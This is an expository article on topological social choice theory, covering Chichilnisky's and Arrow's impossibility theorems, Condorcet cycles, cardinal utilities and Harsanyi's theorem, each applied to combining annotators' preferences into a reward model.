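Suppose every annotator likes both length and formality, or likes one and is indifferent to the other, so that all directions lie between 0° and 90°. This quarter of the circle is contractible. For one annotator at 0° and one at 90°, the average arrow ends at (0.5, 0.5), inside the circle. Moving that point directly away from the centre until it reaches the arc gives 45°. Moving it straight up to the arc, which keeps the average weight on length and raises the weight on formality, gives 60°. Moving it horizontally to the arc gives 30°. All three moves are retractions, so all three formulas are Chichilnisky rules, and the theorem gives no reason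 to prefer one of them.

Two Chichilnisky rules on the same space can give very different results. If no annotator may hold exactly 180°, the remaining directions form a contractible arc, and averaging angles measured from −180° to 180° becomes a Chichilnisky rule, although it still turns 179° and −179° into 0°. Another Chichilnisky rule on this arc returns the largest angle that any annotator holds, which is 179° for the same pair. But if ninety-nine annotators are at 0° and one is at 90°, this second rule returns 90°. Contractibility makes the axioms compatible, but they are weak enough to allow both rules.

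### One group size, and spaces with infinitely many cells

An impossibility result that assumes a rule for every n does not rule out a rule for a developer's particular number of annotators. Weinberger (2004), in *On the topological social choice model*, proved a stronger result for finite connected complexes. If such a space has a Chichilnisky rule for even one n greater than 1, it is contractible. The degree argument had already ruled out every group size on circles and spheres, and Weinberger's theorem does the same for every other finite connected complex that is not contractible.

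Eckmann, Ganea and Hilton published the result for compact polyhedra even earlier, in 1962, and Hilton later gave a shorter proof. In that proof, a rule for n people gives the space a continuous multiplication that has a neutral element up to homotopy. By a theorem of Browder, if a compact connected polyhedron with such a multiplication is not contractible, the group that describes its highest-dimensional hole is a copy of the integers. But the rule also makes that group divisible by n, which the integers are not, so the space must be contractible. The 1962 result already implied Weinberger's finite case, because every finite CW complex is homotopy equivalent to a compact polyhedron and the rule needs to satisfy the axioms only up to homotopy.

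Both theorems depend on finiteness. Suppose a preference is a way of dividing a strip into bands of two alternating colours, with no limit on the number of bands, and swapping the two colours everywhere gives the same preference. Two preferences are close if, after a swap where necessary, they differ only on a small part of the strip. For three annotators, let the rule colour a spot dark when an odd number of them do. If one annotator swaps the colours, the result's colours swap too, so it is still the same preference. This rule is continuous and anonymous, and it returns any pattern that all three share.

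Two annotators have no Chichilnisky rule on the same space, because such a rule would require every loop to be twice some loop, up to continuous deformation. When a boundary enters an all-light strip at the left end and moves right, leaving dark behind it, the strip ends up all dark. That counts as the same preference, so the path is a loop. It cannot shrink to a point, but any loop in this space can when travelled twice, so this one is not twice any loop. Lauwers reports Chichilnisky's general result that when a rule exists for a prime number n of people, every element of the homotopy groups returns to zero after some number of repetitions that has no factor in common with n. The three-annotator rule fits this result, since n is 3 and the number of repetitions is 2. If we allow at most ten boundaries on the strip, the space becomes finite, and by Weinberger's theorem three annotators have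 no rule either. The odd-number rule fails there because it can combine three patterns with ten boundaries each into one with thirty.

Some infinite complexes with holes have rules for every n, and Weinberger characterised them completely. *On the homotopy type of choice spaces* (Samaga, 2018) describes them, up to homotopy, as products of rational Eilenberg–MacLane spaces. Each factor has only one nonzero homotopy group, and every element of that group is divisible by every positive whole number. One such space is an endless chain of circles joined by tubes. The first tube lets one turn round the first circle deform into two turns round the second, the next lets one turn round the second deform into three round the third, and so on. When one of two annotators goes once round the first circle, the group preference can go once round the second, which is half as much. On an ordinary circle,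 half a turn does not end where it began. But the chain needs infinitely many cells, so it will not arise if a developer describes annotators by a fixed number of weights under finitely many polynomial conditions.

Hilton gives another exception, the n-solenoid, which is compact but not a polyhedron. When n is 2, each of its points consists of an angle, a half of that angle, a half of that half, and so on forever. Halving is ambiguous on the circle because both 0° and 180° give 0° when doubled. Each point of the solenoid includes a choice of half at every stage, so two people can average their positions by adding those halves.

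Lauwers also lists simpler spaces that are not CW complexes and still have Chichilnisky rules. The ordinary average works on the rational numbers. It fails on the irrational numbers, since √2 and −√2 average to 0, but taking the smallest number works there. The comb space is a segment from 0 to 1 with upright teeth at 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A rule on this space can combine the smallest horizontal position with the smallest height. The comb is contractible, but a space made from two combs has no nonzero homotopy groups and still is not contractible. The last step of the argument from homotopy groups therefore fails without the CW condition.

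### Continuous majority rule

Samaga also studied majority functions, which are continuous rules that return y whenever more than half of the people hold y. On a connected CW complex that is locally finite, meaning that each point has a neighbourhood that meets only finitely many cells, these functions exist for every group size if the space is contractible. Conversely, if a majority function exists for some group of at least three people, the space is contractible. Samaga states this converse for any number of people, but it fails for two, because "more than half" then means both and a dictatorship qualifies even on the circle, which is not contractible.

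The converse has a short proof. Suppose one of three or more annotators follows a loop while the others stay at its starting point. The others are a majority, so the group preference does not move. If all the annotators follow the loop together, the group preference traces the sum of the loops it would trace if each moved alone, which is zero. But because they all agree, the group preference also follows the same loop they do, so every loop is zero. The same argument applies to the higher homotopy groups. It uses neither anonymity nor division by n, so it also covers the endless chain of circles, which has Chichilnisky rules for every n but no majority function for three or more people.

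To prove existence, Samaga fixes the outcome wherever a majority agrees and extends the function continuously to all other profiles. On the disc, with an odd number of annotators, one such function returns the point with the smallest total distance to the annotators' positions. If 51 annotators are at p and 50 are at q, the outcome is p. If one of the 51 then moves in a straight line to q, the outcome moves with that annotator the whole way. The ordinary average would move only 1/101 of the distance. Any continuous majority rule gives a single annotator this much power when two camps are nearly equal.

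### Testing a particular space

Contractibility can be hard to check. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites (2017), in *Solving the Social Choice Problem Under Equality Constraints*, complained that the theorem replaces one difficult problem with another and states the answer in terms far from the original question. They looked for tests that use only calculus. In their setting, each person names a favourite from a set of alternatives, but the axioms are the same as for preferences, so the tests also apply to preference spaces.

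Their basic test concerns a bounded set defined by m smooth equations in more than m variables. If the gradients of the equations are linearly independent at every point of the set, no Chichilnisky rule exists, because the set is then a closed manifold (a shape without an edge, like a circle or a sphere) and none of its connected components is contractible. By Sard's theorem, the gradient condition holds for almost every choice of the constants on the right-hand sides of the equations, so equality constraints of this kind almost always rule out a Chichilnisky rule.

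Suppose all the equations but the last satisfy the gradient condition and define a bounded, connected set Y. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites proved, under a mild technical condition, that a rule can then exist only if the constant in the last equation is the largest or smallest value its function takes on Y. For example, the equation w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1 defines a sphere of possible weights. Adding the equation w₃ = c, with c strictly between −1 and 1, gives a circle, for which no rule exists. If c = 1, the result is a single point, for which a rule does exist.

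They also proved a converse: for almost all smooth functions, choosing the largest or smallest value ensures that a rule exists. In their example, a group must choose a firm's inputs, and the paradox disappears if the owner insists on the best attainable performance. But almost every smooth function reaches its maximum on Y at only one point, so this usually leaves the group nothing to decide. When the maximum or minimum is reached at more than one point, the impossibility can return. If the last equation is w₃² = 0, it sets w₃² to its smallest value on the sphere, and the remaining set is again a circle. The tests also don't cover inequalities, such as requiring that no weight be negative, which would reduce the sphere to a contractible piece.

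In *Higher Social Choice*, Macías-Virgós, Pereira-Sáez and Simón-García (2025) measure how badly a space fails by the smallest number of pieces into which the set of profiles can be divided so that each piece has its own continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule. They also require a "close compromise", meaning that every person can move gradually from their own preference to the group's, along a path that varies continuously with the profile.

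For two annotators on the circle, three pieces are enough. When their arrows are not exactly opposed, the rule averages them. When they are exactly opposed, it picks the one strictly between 0° and 180°. For the remaining pair, at 0° and 180°, it picks 0°. The number of pieces needed grows with the group. Macías-Virgós and colleagues prove that it is at least as large as a quantity from the theory of robot motion planning. For n people, that quantity is at least n on any connected finite complex that is not contractible, so a hundred annotators on a circle would need at least a hundred pieces.

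### Infinitely many people

With infinitely many people, the axioms can conflict even on a contractible space. *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* reports that Efimov, Koshevoy and Lauwers proved this for the product topology, in which a sequence of profiles converges if each person's preference converges. Suppose people alternate between two different preferences, p and q. Anonymity lets us swap people without changing the outcome, so we can fill the first thousand places with p, or the first million. These rearranged profiles converge to the one in which everybody holds p, so by continuity and unanimity the outcome must be p. The same argument with q shows that the outcome must also be q.

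This argument fails under a stricter notion of closeness, which requires everyone's preferences to be close by the same margin. On a closed interval, the least upper bound of everyone's preferences is then a Chichilnisky rule. The long-run average is not, because it depends on the order of the list. We can rearrange the alternating list so that q appears only in every hundredth place, which changes its apparent share from a half to 1%. A rule that is fully anonymous over an infinite list therefore cannot take such shares into account.

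The rules Chichilnisky and Heal constructed for infinite populations give up anonymity instead. Where a sequence of preferences has no limit, the rules use a free ultrafilter, which classifies every set of people as decisive or not. No finite set is decisive, and exactly one of any set and its complement is. If the odd-numbered people hold 0° and the even-numbered people hold 90°, the group preference is the direction held by the decisive half. If each odd-numbered person then swaps preferences with the next person, the group preference changes to the other direction.

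With a continuum of people, one for each number between 0 and 1, shares of the population have a definite size. *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* defines anonymity to mean that the result stays the same when blocks of equal size swap preferences, and it uses a uniform notion of closeness for profiles. The original theorem still holds under these definitions, so on a parafinite CW complex, a rule for the continuum exists if and only if the space is contractible. A rule for the continuum gives a rule for n people if we divide the interval into n equal blocks and assign one person's preference to each. In the other direction, if the space is contractible, we can construct a rule for the continuum by replacing the average with an integral. If 70% of the population hold p and 30% hold q, the rule forms 0.7p + 0.3q in the convex hull and then retracts it onto the preference space.

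## Does the impossibility hold when people rank a finite list of answers?

Annotators usually rank three or four fixed answers rather than report a direction on a circle. Chichilnisky's impossibility does not hold for these rankings under the discrete topology, because every rule for combining them is continuous. A developer could adopt the ranking that the most annotators submit, settle ties alphabetically, and satisfy all of Chichilnisky's axioms. Rankings still face an impossibility, Arrow's theorem, when independence replaces continuity. Baryshnikov's *Unifying impossibility theorems* (1993) connects the two results by proving Arrow's theorem with a topological technique close to Chichilnisky's.

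### A ring of six rankings

Baryshnikov's construction starts from pairwise comparisons. Three answers A, B and C allow six: A>B, B>A, B>C, C>B, A>C and C>A. Each comparison stands for the set of rankings in which it holds, so A>B stands for ABC, ACB and CAB. We draw one point for each set, join two points with a line if their sets share a ranking, and fill in the triangle between three points if all three sets share one. Topologists call this figure the nerve of the sets. Lauwers stresses that the nerve adds nothing to Arrow's model, because it depends only on which sets overlap.

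No line joins A>B to B>A, since no ranking contains both. Each of the six strict rankings fills one triangle, so ABC, for example, fills the triangle with corners A>B, B>C and A>C. Two triangles share an edge when their rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring answers. The six triangles therefore form a closed band in the order ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, ACB and back to ABC. This band can shrink to a circle but not to a point.

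With k answers, the nerve can be deformed into a sphere of dimension k − 2. To see why, we give each answer a score and exclude the case where all scores are equal. Adding a constant to every score changes no comparison, so we can make the scores sum to zero, which leaves k − 1 dimensions. Rescaling the list of scores to length one leaves a sphere of dimension k − 2. Each comparison holds on half of this sphere, and wherever several halves overlap, the overlap is contractible, so the nerve theorem guarantees that the nerve has the same shape as the sphere, up to homotopy. With two answers, the sphere has dimension zero and consists of two separate points, which fits the fact that majority voting between two answers works for an odd number of annotators.

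### How Arrow's theorem follows

The same construction works for profiles. Each point records how every annotator ranks one pair of answers, such as "annotator 1 has A>B and annotator 2 has B>A". We join points when a single profile fits all of them. Under independence, every profile that fits a given point for A and B leads to the same group ranking of A and B, so the rule sends that point to either A>B or B>A. If one profile fits several points, the group's ranking for that profile fits all their images, so the rule sends joined points to joined points. The rule therefore extends to a continuous map from the space of profiles to the space of rankings, which means continuity follows from independence, even though it seemed to have no content for a finite list.

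For three answers, each loop in the space of profiles corresponds to a list of n whole numbers, which count each annotator's turns round the ring. As on the circle, each annotator j has a degree d_j, and the degrees add up to the number of turns the group makes when everyone goes round once together. By the Pareto principle, that number is 1. If the rule were anonymous, all the degrees would equal some d, and we would again get n × d = 1. Instead of anonymity, Arrow makes the weaker assumption that there is no dictator, so we still have to work out what the individual degrees can be.

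Lauwers reads annotator j's degree off a loop through three points:

- everyone has A>B;
- everyone has C>A;
- annotator j has B>C, and everyone else has C>B.

The other annotators' three comparisons fit the ranking CAB, so their part of the loop can shrink to a point, while annotator j's comparisons go once round the ring. Everyone has A>B at the first point and C>A at the second, so by the Pareto principle the group does too. If the group has C>B at the third point, its comparisons also fit the ranking CAB, and annotator j's degree is 0. If it has B>C, its comparisons go once round the ring, and annotator j's degree is 1. Since the annotators' degrees add up to 1, exactly one annotator has degree 1, and that annotator's preference between B and C prevails when everyone else has the opposite preference.

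This annotator, j, is a dictator. Suppose j ranks A>B>C and all the others put B last, ordering A and C as they like. The group ranking has A>B because everyone does, and B>C because j prevails. By transitivity it also has A>C, whatever the others think of A and C. By independence, the same holds in every profile where j has A>C, and repeating the step with other answers covers every pair. Baigent's homotopic dictators on the circle could prevail against exact opposition and still have almost no influence elsewhere, but here independence and transitivity extend a victory in one profile to all the others.

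Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2022), in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, give a more elementary proof for two people and three answers, and show that this case implies the theorem for any finite group and any longer list. One version of their argument needs only twelve of the 36 profiles, those in which annotator 1 is one or two places ahead of annotator 2 on the ring. They count turns, but we can also check these profiles directly. Suppose annotator 1 submits BAC and annotator 2 submits ACB, so both have A>C. If annotator 1 prevails on A and B, the group has B>A and A>C, so it must have B>C, and annotator 1 also prevails on B and C. Going round the ring gives six such implications, and the last leads back to the first. Annotator 1 therefore prevails in every disagreement or in none, so one of the two annotators is a dictator.

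Baryshnikov and Root (2023), in *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, adapted the construction to rules that pick a single winner. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule always picks the same person's favourite if there are at least three answers, every answer can win, and nobody can ever gain by submitting a false ranking. Baryshnikov and Root cover the k answers with k sets, each of which omits one answer. The nerve of these sets is again a sphere of dimension k − 2 (a hollow triangle for three answers, a hollow tetrahedron for four), and they again use degrees to identify one person. They knew of no earlier topological proof, but *A topological proof of Eliaz's unified theorem of social choice theory* covers both this theorem and Arrow's as special cases.

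### Condorcet cycles

A Condorcet cycle is a majority preference that runs in a circle. Suppose three annotators submit the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so each of these preferences wins two to one. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence and the Pareto principle and has no dictator, but here it doesn't produce a ranking. No reward can reproduce the result, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

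These cycles are the holes in the ring. We can draw eight triangles on the six points without joining a comparison to its reverse. Six are rankings, and the other two are the possible cycles, one with corners A>B, B>C, C>A and the other with corners B>A, C>B, A>C. The cycles stay empty because no ranking fits them. Their outlines are the two rims of the band, and filling them in would turn the band into an octahedron, which has the shape of a sphere. But the three annotators above correspond to a filled triangle in the space of profiles, since people can hold those rankings. Majority voting sends the corners of this filled triangle to the corners of an empty one, which no continuous map to the band can do.

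Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, studied how this figure changes when the cycles are treated as objects in their own right. In rock-paper-scissors, a cycle is legitimate, and the two directions give two different sets of rules. If preferences must be transitive, a cycle is a contradiction, because A>B and B>C imply A>C but the cycle contains C>A. The other comparisons reverse in the same way, so each cycle implies all six comparisons. Livson and colleagues therefore treat the two cycles as one object and glue the two rims of the band together. The cycle A>B>C>A runs round the band in one direction and A>C>B>A in the other, so they have to flip one rim before gluing. The result is a Klein bottle, which is non-orientable, meaning that a clockwise arrow can travel along a closed path on the surface and come back anticlockwise.

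Livson and colleagues use this to restate Arrow's theorem. They take a rule that satisfies independence and the Pareto principle, allow it to return a cycle, and build a surface from its possible outcomes. The surface is orientable exactly when the rule has a dictator. They acknowledge that this is a reformulation and not a new proof. It relies on the earlier result that every such rule without a dictator returns a cycle for some profile, so orientability only indicates whether a cycle is among the outcomes.

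For the restatement, they also fill in the glued cycle and identify the result as the real projective plane, another non-orientable surface. This is doubtful because, if the two triangles are glued together along with their edges, three sheets meet at the glued rim (the two ends of the band and the filled triangle), and a surface never has more than two sheets meeting along an edge. The Klein bottle would work equally well for the restatement.

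The same contradiction can arise when each annotator compares separate pairs of responses instead of ranking one list. Suppose three annotators give length and formality the weights (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (1, −1). They compare a long answer with an equally formal short one, a formal answer with an equally long casual one, and a long casual answer with a short formal one. Majorities choose the long answer, the casual answer and the short formal answer. No pair of weights explains all three choices, because anyone who likes length and dislikes formality would prefer the long casual answer in the last comparison.

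Hiroaki Terao extended Arrow's theorem to systems of yes-or-no comparisons like this one, provided that the comparisons do not split into independent groups. *A topological proof of Terao's generalized Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Okura, 2024) proves the extension by generalising Baryshnikov's construction. In the example, the three comparisons divide the plane of weights into six sectors, arranged in a ring like the six rankings. Terao's theorem therefore implies that only a dictatorship can decide each comparison from the labels on that comparison alone, respect unanimity, and always give results consistent with some pair of weights.

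### Is contractibility the right test?

If nobody holds either of two neighbouring rankings on the ring, such as CAB and ACB, the triangles for the other four rankings form a contractible strip. Lauwers reports Baryshnikov's observation that rules satisfying Arrow's conditions then exist. Baryshnikov and others conjectured that, for any restricted set of profiles, such rules exist exactly when the corresponding space is contractible.

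Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol showed that a rule can satisfy Arrow's conditions even when the space of profiles has a hole and so is not contractible. In their example, A and B are right-wing parties, C is a left-wing party, and no voter ranks C in the middle. With two voters, the first can decide the order of A and B while the second decides whether C comes top or bottom. The outcome is always a ranking, the rule satisfies independence and the Pareto principle, and neither voter is a dictator. Majority voting with an odd number of voters also works, and it is anonymous. It never produces a cycle here because everyone who ranks A above C also ranks B above C, and vice versa.

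### Ties as a substitute for small changes

Other finite versions of the problem keep anonymity and unanimity but replace continuity with a discrete condition. Lauwers describes one by Baryshnikov in which n people choose among picnic sites around a lake. If one person switches to a neighbouring site, the group's choice may move by at most one site. With more than 2n sites, no anonymous and unanimous rule satisfies this condition.

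Fang's theorem of September 2026 applies to rankings and uses ties in place of small changes. As before, we give the answers scores that add up to zero. Setting pairs of scores equal divides the space of scores into cells, each corresponding to one ranking, possibly with ties. For three answers, the cells divide the unit circle into six arcs, which are the strict rankings, and the six points between them, where two answers tie. For example, the point between ABC and BAC is the ranking with A and B tied above C. One ranking is a face of another if we can get it from the other just by turning strict comparisons into ties.

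A rule is face-monotonic if, whenever annotators turn strict comparisons into ties, the group's new ranking is a face of its old one. This means the group's ranking may lose strict comparisons but not gain or reverse any.

Fang shows that the Borda count, a common scoring rule, violates this condition. It gives an annotator's first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0 points, and tied answers share their points equally. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB give every answer 3 points, and an alphabetical tie-break makes the group's ranking ABC. If the first annotator instead reports A and B as tied above C, A has 2.5 points, B has 3.5 and C has 3. The group's ranking becomes BCA, which reverses the comparisons of A with B and A with C. If the top two answers go on to a final round, an annotator who is indifferent between A and B does better by pretending to prefer A, since that keeps C out.

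The theorem concerns a set P of rankings that may contain ties but does not include total indifference. Its order complex has a point for each ranking in P. It joins two points when one ranking is a face of the other, and fills in a triangle or higher-dimensional cell when several rankings form a chain, each a face of the next. Fang proves that:

Suppose two or more people each choose a ranking from a set P, and some rule returns a ranking in P for every profile of their choices. If the rule is anonymous, unanimous and face-monotonic, then every connected component of the order complex of P is contractible.

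In Fang's proof, a face-monotonic rule extends to a continuous map between order complexes because it sends chains of profiles to chains of rankings. The order complex of the profiles is equivalent to the product of n copies of the order complex of P, and the extended map is still anonymous and unanimous. The map is therefore a Chichilnisky rule for n people on a finite complex, so by Weinberger's theorem each component of that complex must be contractible. If P contains every ranking of three or more answers except total indifference, its order complex is a sphere, which is not contractible, so no anonymous and unanimous face-monotonic rule exists for any group of two or more. This result does not assume independence.

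The theorem does not rule out continuous aggregation when annotators cannot report ties. No strict ranking is a face of another, so the order complex of strict rankings consists of isolated points, each of which is contractible. The theorem also does not rule out aggregation in the three-party example. If voters in that example may tie A and B, the order complex consists of two separate arcs, one with C at the bottom and one with C at the top. Baryshnikov's construction connects these two sets of rankings because ABC and CAB both contain A>B, whereas Fang's connects rankings only through ties.

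The converse is an open question. Contractible components guarantee a continuous rule on the order complex, but that rule need not send lists of rankings to rankings. Fang has constructed face-monotonic rules only for some restricted sets of rankings, such as those that all put the same answer last.

Fang excludes total indifference because it is a face of every ranking. Including it would join every point of the order complex to a single tip, forming a cone that can always shrink to that tip, so the condition would rule out nothing. One suitable rule would then be to adopt the ranking with the most strict comparisons among the faces shared by all annotators' rankings. Fang uses this rule where everyone puts the same answer last, and the same reasoning shows that it is anonymous, unanimous and face-monotonic on the full set of rankings, including total indifference. For ABC and BAC, it returns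 A and B tied above C. But if ninety-nine annotators submit ABC and one submits BCA, it returns total indifference, even though all hundred rank B above C.

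## Does it help to record how strongly people prefer things?

Chichilnisky (1980) attributed the paradox of social choice partly to voting, which records how people rank options but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Annotators can express that strength through ratings, but Chichilnisky proved in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* (a 1983 working paper, published in 1985) that ratings do not remove the impossibility if each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

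Suppose an annotator rates answers A, B and C at 9, 7 and 4. Someone who uses the scale differently might express the same view as 90, 70 and 40, or as 5, 3 and 0. Two lists of utilities represent the same cardinal preference if we can turn one into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. This preserves the ratios between gaps, so in all three lists the gap between A and B is two fifths of the gap between A and C.

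Choices between lotteries can reveal the same information. If this annotator maximises expected utility, they value getting B for certain exactly as much as a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Economists call utilities of this kind von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

Chichilnisky gives each cardinal preference a single representative by subtracting the lowest utility from every entry, then dividing the results by the largest one. The ratings 9, 7 and 4 become 1, 0.6 and 0. Every preference then runs from 0 to 1, except total indifference, which is a list of zeros.

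### Six edges of a cube

With three answers, each rescaled preference is a point in a cube with sides of length one. Unless a person is totally indifferent, at least one coordinate is 0 and at least one is 1. The preferences of people who aren't totally indifferent therefore fill six of the cube's twelve edges. These six edges form a closed loop through the corners (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1).

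On the edge from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), A has utility 1, C has utility 0, and B moves from 0 to 1. The points between the ends of this edge are all the cardinal preferences with the ranking ABC. At the loop's corners, two answers tie. The loop is therefore the ring of six rankings again, and the strength of each person's preference determines their position along an edge. Recording intensities adds points to the ring but doesn't fill the hole in the middle. Total indifference is the point (0, 0, 0), which is at least one unit away from every point on the loop.

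Chichilnisky shows that for n answers, the preferences other than total indifference form a sphere of dimension n − 2. She divides each list of utilities by its sum, which turns the loop for three answers into the outline of a triangle and gives the surface of a tetrahedron for four.

As with linear preferences, total indifference is an isolated point, so a continuous rule cannot move the group preference between it and the sphere of other preferences. Any Chichilnisky rule for three or more options would therefore give a Chichilnisky rule on a sphere, which the theorem about spheres rules out.

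Averaging fails because a small change in one annotator's utilities can reverse the group's preferences. Suppose one annotator assigns options A, B and C utilities of (1, 0.6, 0) and another assigns them (0, 0.41, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.505, 0.5), which rescales to (0, 1, 0), putting B far above the other two. If the second annotator's utility for B falls to 0.39, the average becomes (0.5, 0.495, 0.5), which rescales to (1, 0, 1), putting B far below them.

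### Infinitely many options

Chichilnisky also found that rules exist when the list of options is infinite. A sphere in infinitely many dimensions is contractible, and a continuous map with a continuous inverse can stretch it onto a whole vector space. Her rule moves each person's preference to that vector space, averages them there, and moves the average back. By contrast, Kalai and Schmeidler had shown earlier that Arrow's conditions conflict for cardinal preferences whether the list is finite or infinite. Chichilnisky explains that their independence condition, which she does not require, reduces the infinite problem to a finite one.

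She warns that her rules are not robust, because each is the limit of rules that violate unanimity on ever larger finite sets of options. We can derive a related defect from the finite theorem. Suppose everyone is indifferent among all the options after the tenth. If the group always shared this indifference, the rule would amount to a Chichilnisky rule for eleven options, counting everything after the tenth as one option, but no such rule exists. So for some profile, the group must strictly rank two options that every member considers equally good.

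If each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of qualities, and the group's reward must be one too, the directions form a sphere of finite dimension. The infinite case therefore doesn't apply, even though a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses.

### A common unit and a nearby zero

Chichilnisky points out that ordinary numerical utilities don't cause this difficulty. If everyone's numbers mean the same thing, the lists of utilities form a vector space, and averaging them is a continuous, anonymous rule that respects unanimity. This result depends on two assumptions.

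The first is a common unit of strength. With it, an annotator with utilities 5, 3 and 0 cares ten times as much as one with 0.5, 0.3 and 0, even though their cardinal preferences are the same. The second is that total indifference lies next to the other preferences. As someone's utilities shrink to 0.05, 0.03 and 0, then to 0.005, 0.003 and 0, they gradually approach indifference, and a group preference can pass through the region near indifference as it moves between opposite views.

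A common unit is not enough if we exclude indifference. For three options, the possible utilities, ignoring added constants, form a plane, and excluding indifference removes its centre, which leaves a space with the same hole as a circle. If we instead treat indifference as close to other preferences but have no common unit, every preference must count as arbitrarily close to indifference. In Huang's example, the utilities x, x/2, x/3 and so on all represent the same preference, yet they converge to indifference. Continuity then places almost no limit on what happens near a tie.

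### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational observer who respects people's preferences has to add up their utilities. In the version given by d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, the individuals and a moral observer all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the observer is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The observer's utility W must then have the form

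W = β₁U₁ + … + βₙUₙ + γ,

where U₁, …, Uₙ are the individuals' utilities and the other letters are constants.

The proof starts with two options that give every individual the same utility. They must also give the observer the same utility, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities. A lottery with even chances of two outcomes gives each person, including the observer, the midpoint of their utilities for those outcomes. The same holds for any other odds, with a weighted average in place of the midpoint. Since W preserves all such mixtures, it is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

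The theorem never compares one person's utilities with another's, but it doesn't solve the problem of units, because its weights depend on the scale we choose for each person's utilities. If we multiply annotator 1's utilities by ten, their preferences stay the same, and dividing β₁ by ten leaves W unchanged. A large weight may therefore mean that annotator 1 counts for a lot, or only that we wrote their utilities in small numbers. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the weights cannot be fixed independently of the utilities they multiply. If they change with the utilities, the formula is no longer a utilitarian rule.

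D'Aspremont and Mongin describe two further gaps. Some weights may be zero or negative, unless the observer must also prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The weights may also not be unique, unless for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

To obtain equal weights, they let the utility numbers vary and require the observer to be indifferent when people swap them. This treats a utility of 5 as equally important whoever has it. They also show that, for an observer who looks only at utilities, the independence axiom of expected utility theory is equivalent to requiring that the observer's ranking stay the same when we multiply everyone's utilities by one common positive number and add a different constant for each person. The axioms in this version therefore make differences in utility comparable between people,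 but not levels.

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that has to combine everyone's preferences into one utility function. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The post recommends agreeing on a way to normalise each person's utilities and then adding them, arguing that any other method can lead to choices that are bad for everyone. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the utilities but doesn't specify how to normalise them.

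### Relative utilitarianism

One possible unit for preference strength is the gap between a person's best and worst options. Marchant's *Utilitarianism without individual utilities* describes relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. Dhillon and Mertens derived this rule from axioms in 1999.

Relative utilitarianism uses the same inputs as Chichilnisky's theorem, and Chichilnisky calls the rescaling of those inputs a weak form of comparison between people. The method avoids the impossibility because it does not rescale the average. If two annotators' utilities for answers A, B and C are (1, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.4, 1), every answer averages 0.5. Changing the second annotator's utility for B by 0.01 changes B's average by only 0.005.

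But relative utilitarianism gives a full vote to people who hardly care. An annotator whose raw ratings are 5, 5 and 5.01 counts as (0, 0, 1), the same as one whose ratings are 0, 0 and 10. If the 5.01 falls to 5, the annotator counts as (0, 0, 0) and has no influence. So if ratings do have a common unit, the rule isn't continuous in them.

The choice of scale can also change the winner. Marchant notes that many other normalisations are possible, such as letting each person's utilities run from zero to the number of levels they distinguish among the options. Suppose three annotators have utilities (1, 0, 0.1) for A, B and C, and four have (0, 1, 0). Under relative utilitarianism, B beats A by 4 to 3. Under the alternative, the first three annotators distinguish three levels, so their utilities run from 0 to 3, while the other four distinguish two, so theirs run from 0 to 2. A then beats B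 by 9 to 8.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. If one annotator gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, and another does the reverse, the two answers tie. If an answer D is added that the first annotator finds as bad as B and the second finds terrible, the second annotator's utilities, still on a scale from 0 to 1, might become 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for D. A then wins by 1.9 to 1, although neither annotator has changed their mind about A and B.

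Marchant adds that even a rule based only on people's choices between lotteries implicitly compares how much outcomes matter to different people. It gives the same numbers to two people with the same preferences over lotteries, although the outcome may matter far more to one of them. Bradley–Terry training is open to the same objection because it treats a 73% chance of choosing one response over another as a reward gap of about one, whoever the annotator is.

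### Ties that no rule can avoid

Allowing the group preference to have a length, as an average does, removes the impossibility but makes some ties inevitable. The following corollary is a derivation from the theorem about spheres, not a result that Chichilnisky states:

Suppose two or more people each report a direction in a space of two or more dimensions, and a rule combines their directions into a vector in that space. If the rule is continuous, does not depend on who reported which direction, and returns p whenever everyone reports p, then it returns the zero vector for some combination of reports.

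If the vector were never zero, we could divide it by its length to get a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule on the circle or sphere, which is impossible. The corollary needs at least two dimensions because one dimension has only two directions, and an odd number of people cannot split evenly between them. On the circle, an odd number of people can still average to zero, as three annotators at 0°, 120° and 240° do.

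If the group's reward is a weighted sum of length and formality, a zero vector gives every response the same score. A nonlinear group reward need not be flat everywhere. But if its slope at each response also varies continuously with the profile, the same argument shows that for any response, some profile makes the slope there zero.

Near a tie, small changes in preferences can turn the group direction by a large angle. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators are at 0°, wanting longer answers, and 49 are at 180°, wanting shorter ones. The arrows add up to (51 − 49, 0) = (2, 0), so the average points to 0° and has a length of 0.02. If two people move from 0° to 90°, wanting more formal answers instead, the sum becomes (49 − 49, 2) = (0, 2). The group direction turns by 90° and now points toward formality, with no component for length, although 98 of the 100 annotators care only about length.

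Changes of a few degrees can have a similar effect if many people make them. If the 49 annotators at 180° all move to 177°, the sum becomes about (2.07, 2.56), and the group direction turns by 51°.

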